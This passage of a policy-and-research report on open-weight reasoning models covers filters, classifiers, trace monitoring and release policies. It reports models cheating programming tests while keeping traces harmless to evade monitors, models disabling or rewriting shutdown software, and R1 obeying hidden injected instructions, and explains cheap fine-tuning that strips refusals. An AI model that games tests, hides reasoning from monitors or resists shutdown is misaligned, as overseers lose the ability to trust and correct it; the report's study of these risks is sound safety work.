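operations. A data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about nine hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that comes to less than $20.

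The same attack on a model like R1, which uses 37 billion weights per token, would cost roughly $90 by this estimate, though the attacker would need many chips to hold the model. Casper and colleagues similarly say that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model that withstands an attack at this price may not withstand one with a hundred times the budget.

The harder part for an attacker may be obtaining good training data. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can restore a model's habit of compliance, but teaching it a missing field of science requires a large amount of accurate material and enough knowledge to choose it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. Researchers could find out by giving teams with different levels of biology training a filtered model, a fixed budget and no prepared data, then measuring how much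 knowledge each team restored.

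## Safeguards added by those who run the model

An organisation that runs a downloaded reasoning model can filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its reasoning, and restrict what it can do with tools. For example, the filter DeepSeek uses on its own service reduced the share of questions to which R1 gave unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%, with no change to the weights.

### DeepSeek's risk control system

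DeepSeek describes this filter, its "risk control system", in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. After each exchange, a program compares the user's message with a list of words common in unsafe conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3 writes a short analysis and lists the standards that the reply violates, or returns −1 if it violates none. The system uses this result to decide whether to withdraw the reply.

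Most companies would want some of these standards, such as the ban on advice about making weapons. Others reflect DeepSeek's own circumstances, such as the rules that replies must comply with local policies, must not predict earthquakes or stock market crashes in the next six months, and must not teach users to bypass network restrictions. Harmful content counts as a violation even if it comes with a disclaimer.

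DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service build a similar system and adapt the standards. The supplement includes the whole review prompt, and V3's weights are public, but a deployer has to compile its own keyword list.

The table gives R1 and V3 results as percentages of answers. Withdrawn replies count as refusals, and the last column is the percentage left after subtracting unsafe answers and refusals.

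| Model and test | Filter | Unsafe | Refused | Answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, direct questions | Off | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| R1, direct questions | On | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| R1, jailbreaks | Off | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| R1, jailbreaks | On | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |
| V3, jailbreaks | Off | 36.4 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
| V3, jailbreaks | On | 2.3 | 46.5 | 51.2 |

Under jailbreaks, the filter provided nearly all the safety of R1's service, but it could only remove bad answers, not replace them with good ones. With the filter on, R1 and V3 were almost equally safe under jailbreaks, but V3 gave a safe answer to half the questions and R1 to only 8%. The safety in a model's weights therefore still matters to a deployer with a good filter, because it determines how often users get a useful reply.

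The filter also withdrew some safe answers. On direct questions, refusals rose by 21.7 percentage points, while unsafe answers fell by 16.7. The other five points came from safe answers, so roughly one withdrawal in four was unnecessary. The test used only questions about risky subjects, so it does not measure how often the filter would interrupt ordinary conversations.

The filter stopped a larger share of unsafe answers under jailbreaks than on direct questions. If the keyword list flags a share $k$ of unsafe exchanges and V3 recognises a share $v$ of those, then

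$$u_{\text{after}} = u_{\text{before}}\,(1 - kv)$$

where $u$ is the unsafe rate. The product $kv$ is 0.66 for direct questions and 0.95 for jailbreaks. DeepSeek does not report $k$ and $v$ separately, so it is unclear which stage missed a third of the unsafe answers to direct questions. A deployer should measure both. A low $k$ calls for a better keyword list, while a low $v$ calls for clearer standards or a better reviewer. Jailbreaks may be easier to catch because their wording is distinctive, and because the review prompt tells V3 to look for manipulation. DeepSeek used a fixed collection of jailbreaks, so attacks designed to fool the reviewer might succeed more often.

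The design has two further weaknesses. The keyword list applies only to the user's message, so a harmful reply to an innocent-sounding question may never reach V3. The review also happens after the exchange, so if a service displays text as the model writes it, the user may read a harmful reply before the system withdraws it. Holding each reply until the review is complete would prevent this but make the service slower.

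### Open safety classifiers

A deployer can also run a safety classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are free to download. The OpenAI model applies a written policy that the deployer supplies, much as V3 applies DeepSeek's standards. Classifiers are usually far smaller than V3, so it is practical to check every message and reply with one instead of relying on keywords.

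Tse and colleagues say that such models help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers, and give deployers a starting point for their own safety systems. Some developers publish a classifier alongside their model's weights.

False alarms can be a serious problem even for an accurate classifier, because most conversations are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so more than 90% of its alarms are false. If a more careful reviewer then clears 95% of the false alarms, about 50 remain. A fast first check followed by a slower, better one, as in DeepSeek's system, is therefore a sensible design.

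### Showing, hiding and filtering the trace

A deployer also has to decide what to do with the reasoning trace, and a filter does not make the trace as safe as the answer. With the filter on, 96.3% of R1's HarmBench responses were safe when DeepSeek hid the trace and 89.3% when it counted the trace as part of the response.

Hiding the trace is technically simple. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to mark its reasoning, tool calls and final answer as separate channels, so a deployer can show users only the final answer. Among closed services, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return Claude's reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all, while OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries. Anyone who runs open weights can use any of these options, or show the trace after a classifier has checked it.

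Young found that traces often mention influences on an answer that the answer itself leaves out, so users lose this information when the deployer hides the trace. The deployer can still store the hidden trace and check it for signs of misbehaviour.

### Monitoring the trace

In trace monitoring, a second model reads the first model's reasoning and looks for problems, such as a plan to cheat on a task or get around a restriction. The monitor can then alert a person or stop the first model before it acts.

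*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must write out its reasoning and must need to do so to solve complex problems. The text must be in readable human language and must reflect the reasoning the model actually used. The monitor must be able to recognise harmful behaviour in the text, and the text must help it detect more than it could from the model's actions alone.

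A deployer can test whether the reasoning trace helps a monitor detect misbehaviour by staging examples and running the monitor on the actions, on the trace, and on both together. If the trace adds nothing, the effort is better spent on monitoring actions. Deployers who run the weights themselves have an advantage in these tests because they can see the complete trace, which many closed services do not provide.

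Monitoring also helps only if it is running. OpenAI has said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been switched on.

### How training can hide misbehaviour

It may seem natural to use a monitor's alerts as a training signal and penalise the model for bad thoughts. The reward would then be

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda M$$

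where $M$ is 1 if the monitor finds something wrong in the trace and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a model earns 1 for passing a set of programming tests, solves the problem honestly 30% of the time, and can always pass by cheating. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, honest work earns 0.3 on average, cheating with a trace that mentions it earns 0.5, and cheating with an innocent-looking trace earns 1. RL will favour the last of these if the model ever tries it. A larger penalty makes open cheating less attractive but does nothing about hidden cheating.

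According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when they penalised bad reasoning in traces during RL, the model went on cheating while its traces came to look harmless. The paper also describes McCarthy and colleagues' finding that penalising particular strings of text leads to encoded reasoning, and Haskins and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the trace. A company might therefore cause the same problem, without penalising anything, by fine-tuning a model on internal documents that describe its monitoring.

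In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its trace. Hidden tests showed that 86.3% of its programs were cheats. The monitor caught 1.4% of these and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other programs, so an alert was no longer evidence of cheating.

The team then tried to repair the model by rewarding traces that make the final output more predictable. For each question, the model wrote $n$ traces, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives output $i$ after trace $k$. The reward for trace $i$ was

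$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where $T_i$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If the output were equally likely after every trace, its own trace would reveal nothing about it and the reward would be zero. The method uses no monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade.

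In a second version, the team also limited how much the output that follows a given trace could change, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code. The table gives percentages.

| Version of the model | Cheated | Solved honestly | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Repaired with the reward alone | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
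| Repaired with the reward and the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With both parts of the method, undetected cheats fell from 85% of all programs to about 17%, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. This result is for one small model, and a deployer would have to notice the problem before trying to fix it.

### Shorter traces

Long traces are expensive, so many deployers will want to train a model to reason more briefly. Anwar and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-120b. A language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easy it was to follow. After 200 steps of training for brevity, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME. The repair method recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the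 loss.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three ways of shortening their traces. To measure faithfulness, they had other models predict the trained model's answers to related questions, with and without its trace:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

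Here $a$ is the share of correct predictions. If the trace raises $a$ from 60% to 72%, the gain is 0.12/0.40, or 30% of the possible improvement.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent. In one test, an OLMo model predicted diabetes from patient records. Before the training, it gave the same answer to the same question 99.4% of the time, and its answers almost always followed the patient's glucose level. Afterwards, its consistency fell to 83.5%. Its traces still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. A deployer who read only the traces could have missed this change.

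However, the shortened traces were still mostly useful for monitoring. The researchers added a misleading influence to some questions, such as a claim that most of a doctor's colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis. The models with shorter traces acknowledged these influences about as often as the original models, but less often when training had shortened the traces very heavily. This drop depended on how much shorter the traces were than the original model's, not on their length in tokens.

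Moderate shortening therefore seems much less harmful to monitoring than training a model to evade a monitor. The two studies also measured different things, since a trace can omit some of the mathematics and still mention a colleague's opinion. The researchers trained with LoRA on maths problems, so fine-tuning all the weights on a company's own data could have different effects.

### How informative traces were in 2026

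*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites work by Guan and colleagues that found most current frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Disclosures from autumn 2026 suggest that monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, a closed model released in September, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was more challenging to monitor than earlier models but that its traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Davies and Bearman, who collected these statements, note that the companies based them mainly on their own private tests.

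Models may also be getting better at controlling what their traces contain. OpenAI found that Astra could do this much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while Google DeepMind found no increase for Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for length. A model would probably need this ability to hide something, though having the ability does not mean the model will use it that way.

These findings concern closed models, and open ones may develop differently. Deployers of open models have less published evidence. Young notes that earlier studies of faithfulness covered mostly closed models or a single open family, typically DeepSeek's. But it is easier to check whether an open model's design lets it do more of its reasoning internally, because anyone who downloads the model can see its design. News reports suggested that Astra's design does this, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed it.

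### Limits on tools and permissions

Filters and monitors can miss things, and a person cannot always undo an agent's actions. A deployer therefore also needs limits that do not depend on the model's judgment. For example, an agent that summarises email needs to read messages but not send them. If its account cannot send email, an instruction hidden in a message cannot make it email a password to anyone, however the model responds. Such limits matter for R1, which followed hidden instructions in 40% of Zhou and colleagues' tests.

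Operators can also run model-written code on an isolated machine with no network access and have the agent ask a person before it deletes files or spends money. They should keep logs and shutdown controls where the agent cannot change them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash disabled its shutdown software in 39% of Fangcun AI's tests after a warning, but an agent without permission to alter that software could not do so directly.

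Training can help too. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resolve conflicts between instructions by their source, giving the system prompt the highest priority and tool output the lowest. This works only if the deployer formats the input correctly. If the deployer's software pastes a web page into the user's message, the model may treat instructions on the page as the user's own. The training also only makes the model less likely to obey the wrong source, whereas withholding a permission blocks the action.

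### Re-testing and updates

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals, so deployers need to repeat the safety tests after any training. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test after material changes to the training data, the training methods, the model's design, or its tools and abilities as an agent, and deployers can use the same list. Deployers should also re-test the monitor, because fine-tuning may make a model's traces less informative even if the model refuses as often as before.

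Compression is another reason to re-test a model, because rounding the weights to fewer digits can weaken safeguards. Compression also lets a model run on cheaper hardware. R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, but about 356 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each. OpenAI stored most of gpt-oss's weights at 4.25 bits during post-training, so people download the model in the form that OpenAI trained. Someone who compresses R1 after downloading it, however, is running a version that DeepSeek may never have tested.

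Smaller changes in a model's safety take more test questions to detect. A few dozen harmful requests would be enough to detect a change like the one in Llama-3.1-8B, which went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to complying with 74% of them. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 25% to 30% would require about 1,250 questions for each version of the model. If a model gives no unsafe answers to $n$ questions, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), or 1% for 300 questions.

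Downloaded models also do not update automatically when someone finds a flaw. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for its users. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. A developer can publish a corrected model, but each deployer has to learn about it and install it.

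A deployer that has fine-tuned the old version of a model must repeat the fine-tuning and the tests on the new one. In the meantime, it can change its external filter as a temporary repair, because adding a rule to a reviewer's written standards takes far less time than retraining a model. To do this well, an organisation needs a record of which version it runs, someone who follows the developer's announcements, and a way to switch the service off.

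### Hosting platforms and cloud providers

Most deployers get their models from platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. These platforms can require documentation, check the identity of people who download certain models, and remove dangerous versions. Tse and colleagues regard platforms and deployers as the main remaining points of control after a release. Researchers are also developing ways to trace a modified model to its original, which could help platforms find copies uploaded under new names.

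A platform has no control over a copy of a model once someone has downloaded it. Restrictions on use also tend to disappear, because people who upload modified versions do not reliably keep the original terms.

A cloud company that offers an open model as a ready-made service handles every request, so it can apply the same kinds of external safeguards as the developer of a closed model. It can also install a corrected version for all its customers at once. A company that only rents out servers usually knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but may not see what they ask the model to do.

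### Whom these safeguards protect

A careful deployer can protect its own users from harmful answers and its systems from an agent's mistakes. It can also stop malicious customers from misusing its service, the situation DeepSeek's jailbreak test represented.

These safeguards do not affect someone who runs the model privately to cause harm. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can trivially disable external safeguards, even those the developer supplies with the model. They can leave out the classifier, ignore the reasoning trace and give the agent every permission.

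## How developers and governments decide on release

Companies have made nearly all the decisions to publish the weights of reasoning models, with little involvement from governments. A company must decide which version of the model to test, whether to remove its safeguards first, what to compare the results with, and who can stop the release. DeepSeek published its answers on 3 December 2026, almost two years after it released R1, in the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*.

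### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek now approves models separately for its hosted service and for download, so it can approve a model for only one of them. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company compares each model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models. It makes these comparisons separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale deception) and loss of control (including self-replication). A model that trails the leaders on general benchmarks could still be ahead in one of these areas.

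The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers in each area:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, risk mitigation and approval by the ethics committee |
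| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Approval by the ethics committee, and a red-line analysis that confirms a documented safety margin |

The analysis compares the risk that remains after mitigation with a red line, the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that at L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages. If a model is mediocre at chemistry but as good at hacking as the best closed model, its L3 rating for cyberattacks is enough to keep the weights closed unless DeepSeek can document the margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

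DeepSeek tests every model it considers releasing for download with its service-level safeguards off, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves the model's refusals in place, and anyone with the weights can remove those too. If DeepSeek stops there, a model could score low on a dangerous task because it refused, and be placed in too low a tier. OpenAI avoided this problem with gpt-oss by removing the refusals before testing.

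The tiers depend on what a model can do, but DeepSeek also tests what it tends to do and how well mitigations work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The updated V4 Pro shows why both ability and inclination matter. It sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script in Concordia AI's tests, but its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open models, so it would probably have been L1 throughout and needed no committee approval. Under the new policy, such a model would face only the standard assessment before release.

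DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. 刘 reports that they come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. No outsider is entitled to a vote. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. The people who run the safety tests must be independent of those who manage releases, but both groups work for DeepSeek, which gains from releasing models.

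Outsiders will also find it hard to check the committee's decisions. DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. It will record the safety margin for an L3 model internally but has not committed to publishing the full analysis. Future model cards will have to list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for release, which is more than it used to disclose. In 2025, a source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had tested its models for severe risks, but the company had not announced any results (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*).

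Other Chinese developers have also published few safety results. The research company SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for about 31 of them (3.6%), according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

The policy also qualifies a promise by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2026, he told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle and that DeepSeek would open even its most powerful models, according to Russian accounts of the meeting quoted by АиФ. DeepSeek still describes itself as committed to open weights.

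### Thinking Machines and Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines released the model Inkling on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were on Hugging Face at launch, and that those of a lighter model, Inkling-Small, would follow after testing. The company later explained in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* why it decided to release both.

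The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, ordinary misuse including tasks with tools, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio. The last set covered 17 languages and paired each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, so it could also show whether a model refuses too much.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

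Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyber tests. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines' fine-tuning test was less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines trained the models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained its model to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling result therefore shows what someone could do after removing the refusals, but not what a well-funded group could do after months of specialised training. This limitation is especially relevant because Thinking Machines promotes Inkling as a model to customise. The assessment also gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the "comparable" results were.

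The outside testers did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models. This is limited reassurance, because many of those models comply with most requests when jailbroken.

The table compares the two American releases with DeepSeek's policy.

| | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Thinking Machines, Inkling | DeepSeek, policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the model tested | Refusals removed, with extra training in biology and hacking | Refusals removed | Service filters off |
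| Main reference | "High" risk level, o3 and open models | Existing open models | Strongest open and leading closed models |
| Outside involvement | SecureBio ran tests and METR reviewed the method | Four organisations tested the model | Committee may invite experts |
| What would stop a release | Reaching High, with undisclosed thresholds in biology | Criteria still to come | Insufficient margin below a red line, on expert judgement |

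None of the three gives outsiders a measurable limit they could use to predict or challenge a decision. Thinking Machines is the most open about this. It calls its approach a high-level framework and has promised to publish conditions for stopping a release.

Moonshot AI instead compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, and argued that some of those released at least three months earlier were still better at hacking. Under DeepSeek's policy, the same model would be at least L2 for cyberattacks, because it had the highest score of any open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's security tests. A model can therefore be weaker at hacking than existing closed models and still give new capabilities to people who download weights.

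### When the reference moves

All these comparisons depend on what other companies have already released. The marginal-risk argument can therefore be sound for each release and still allow a large increase in risk over several. If $c_n$ is the dangerous ability of the best open model after release $n$, and each developer accepts a step of at most $s$, then

$$c_n \le c_0 + ns$$

The limit $s$ applies to each step, but nothing limits the total.

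Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose an evaluator gives each model 100 hacking tasks, and the best open model solves 40. A new model that solves 45 looks comparable, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 tasks if the two results are independent. The next developer uses that model as the reference for its own, which solves 50. After five such steps, the best open model solves 65 tasks. That gain of 25 is more than three and a half standard errors, yet every developer could honestly have reported no significant increase.

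DeepSeek's tiers move in a similar way, because both references rise. Epoch AI's general capability index can illustrate this, although DeepSeek's policy uses separate comparisons for each risk area. Imagine a model with a score of 151:

| Date | Leading closed model | Strongest open model listed earlier | Tier of a model scoring 151 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (150.00) | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (145.81) | L3 |
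| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (145.81) | L2 |
| Late April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (158.22) | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | L1 |

In less than nine months, the same weights would move from the strictest tier to the most permissive one without becoming any safer. Moonshot's argument works similarly, because a rule that an open model must stay three months behind the closed frontier determines when an ability becomes downloadable but never bars any ability from release.

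The least cautious developer has the most influence over a moving reference. If one company publishes a model far beyond DeepSeek's red lines, every DeepSeek model that falls just short of that model becomes L1. This is consistent with the marginal-risk argument, because the damage has already been done, but it gives a company that wants to publish a reason to wait for a competitor to go first.

DeepSeek's red-line analysis partly addresses this problem. A red line describes an amount of risk, so it need not rise when other companies release stronger models. At L2 and L3, this could stop a series of releases that each add a little risk. But the protection depends on the red lines staying in place, and DeepSeek could revise the expert judgement behind them without outsiders noticing. OpenAI's High level served the same purpose as a red line for gpt-oss.

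Thinking Machines also rejects a purely relative test. It says that finding a model does not advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient", and that it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. DeepSeek's tiers could miss this kind of risk, since a weaker model that runs on an ordinary laptop might reach far more people than a stronger one that needs a server.

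Thinking Machines also argues that it can be reasonable to relax a restriction over time, because defences change too. A model that would be dangerous today may be less so in a year if software companies have used similar models to fix flaws in their products. But neither the passage of time nor another company's release shows that anyone has made those repairs. A developer who relies on this argument would need evidence about defenders, such as how quickly hospitals install patches. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled how to measure defenders' readiness.

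Developers could reduce the problem by comparing each new release with a fixed reference, such as an open model from January 2025, as well as the moving one. They would run the same tests on both models and publish the total increase along with the latest increase. If a company accepted a 5% rise in expected harm per release but capped the total rise at 50%, it could make eight such releases. The percentages would be hard to estimate, and the cap would work only if competitors counted their releases too. Even so, setting a cap would require someone to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

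### Releasing in stages

Proposals for graded release offer intermediate options between a closed service and a public download. Thinking Machines proposes giving a small group API access first, then opening access to the public under monitoring, and releasing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Anthropic similarly gave a few trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could prepare defences.

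Hosted fine-tuning is one of the intermediate stages. Customers train the model with their own data and training methods, but the provider keeps the weights on its servers and can still watch for abuse and end a customer's access. A malicious customer can achieve more by fine-tuning than by prompting alone, so hosted fine-tuning is riskier than an ordinary API but less risky than open weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, and therefore has a commercial interest in this option.

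Safety researchers often need more than the ability to fine-tune a model, because experiments on activations require direct access to its internals. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted researchers this access before a public release. That would allow work like the experiments on backtracking and refusal directions described earlier, though other researchers could repeat it only if they passed the same vetting.

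How long each stage should last depends on how quickly defenders act. Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights. If users patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every four weeks, 71% are still vulnerable after two weeks and 25% after eight. A short delay may give the developer enough time to repair its own safeguards but not enough to protect the public. In a year-long stage, defenders may end up learning about a model that attackers no longer use.

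Monitored access may show a developer which harmful tasks ordinary users attempt, but someone planning a serious attack has good reason to wait for the weights and work unobserved. The fine-tuning tests are better evidence of what that person could do after release.

Inkling skipped most of these stages, since its weights were available on launch day. Thinking Machines presents the stages as a plan for more capable models, and does not assume they will always end in a public download. This commitment would mean more if the company named the test results that would halt a release, which its promised framework is supposed to do.

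### The argument over a ban

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter opposing a ban on open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

Research on refusals supports arguments both for and against releasing weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by studying open weights. Developers now know not to rely on refusals alone, but the discovery of the refusal direction also made refusals easier to remove. Whether the research helped more than it harmed depends on whether developers can use it to build stronger safeguards.

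Developers have also built some defensive tools from open models. OpenAI made its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and the team that won the US government's AI Cyber Challenge fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Thinking Machines cites both as reasons for wide access to fine-tuning. Developers could have done some of this work through a hosted service, but defenders who must keep their data in-house could not use one.

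Amodei's company sells closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from open ones. Their disagreement is also narrower than a choice between a ban and no rules, because someone who opposes a ban could accept a requirement to test a model with its refusals removed. That requirement would not stop a company from publishing a safe model. It is harder to decide who should be able to block a release when the test goes badly and the company still wants to publish. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep their voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

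### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. It exempts developers of open-source models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators, if the licence is free and open and the weights, architecture and information on use are public. R1's MIT licence qualifies, but a licence that restricts commercial use would not. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

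The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has systemic risk, and the European Commission can add others. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, including with adversarial attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against intrusion. These duties are the same for open and closed models, and the Act does not prohibit publishing weights. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which involves adopting a safety framework much like the policies described above.

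The threshold is a poor fit for reasoning models. At six operations per active weight for each token, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, a third of the threshold. R1-Zero's RL run used 512 chips for about 198 hours. If each chip performed $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the run added roughly $1.5 \times 10^{23}$, or less than 5%. A rule based on training compute therefore barely registers the step that turned the base model into a reasoning model. The Commission's power to designate smaller models could make up for this, provided that it notices them in time.

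Most people who modify an open model also fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For R1, that threshold is about $10^{24}$ operations. The fine-tuning attack whose cost was estimated earlier for a model of R1's size would use less than a ten-thousandth of that.

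In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as the original R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though this would not affect copies people have already downloaded. ChinaTechNews points out that a European company that downloads a model for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, may need to run its own safety tests even if DeepSeek has approved the release.

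### China

China's rules have mainly covered public online services within the country, according to Actualno. Developers released weights on international platforms as research tools and as a way to catch up with American competitors. The government could stop such releases through legal or other means, so Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases also benefited Beijing by bringing Chinese technology into workflows around the world.

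Two developments in autumn 2026 suggest that official attitudes in China are changing. In September, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which warned for the first time that the most powerful models might bypass their protections and resist shutdown. In October, the Chinese government proposed new export controls on AI. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Catherine Thorbecke, The Straits Times, 2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

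Export controls and safety rules serve different purposes, even when both keep weights closed. A government that wants to keep valuable technology at home might block a harmless but commercially important model and allow a riskier one that it considers obsolete. DeepSeek's policy would allow the harmless model and block the riskier one. Foreign companies that build on Chinese models could now face either kind of restriction, and can partly protect themselves by keeping copies of the versions they use.

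### The United States

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open weights for risks but not to restrict them. An export rule issued in January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models while exempting published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models.

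KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that by August 2026 the same administration had floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Large and small American technology companies objected. Some of them depend directly on Chinese models, and Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of Inkling's training.

A ban on using Chinese models would address worries about censorship, hidden behaviour and dependence on a rival country. It would do much less about misuse, because an attacker willing to break into a hospital's network would also be willing to download a banned model, and American open models would remain available. To reduce misuse, a rule would have to cover any model with dangerous abilities, regardless of where it was made, and apply before the developer releases the weights.

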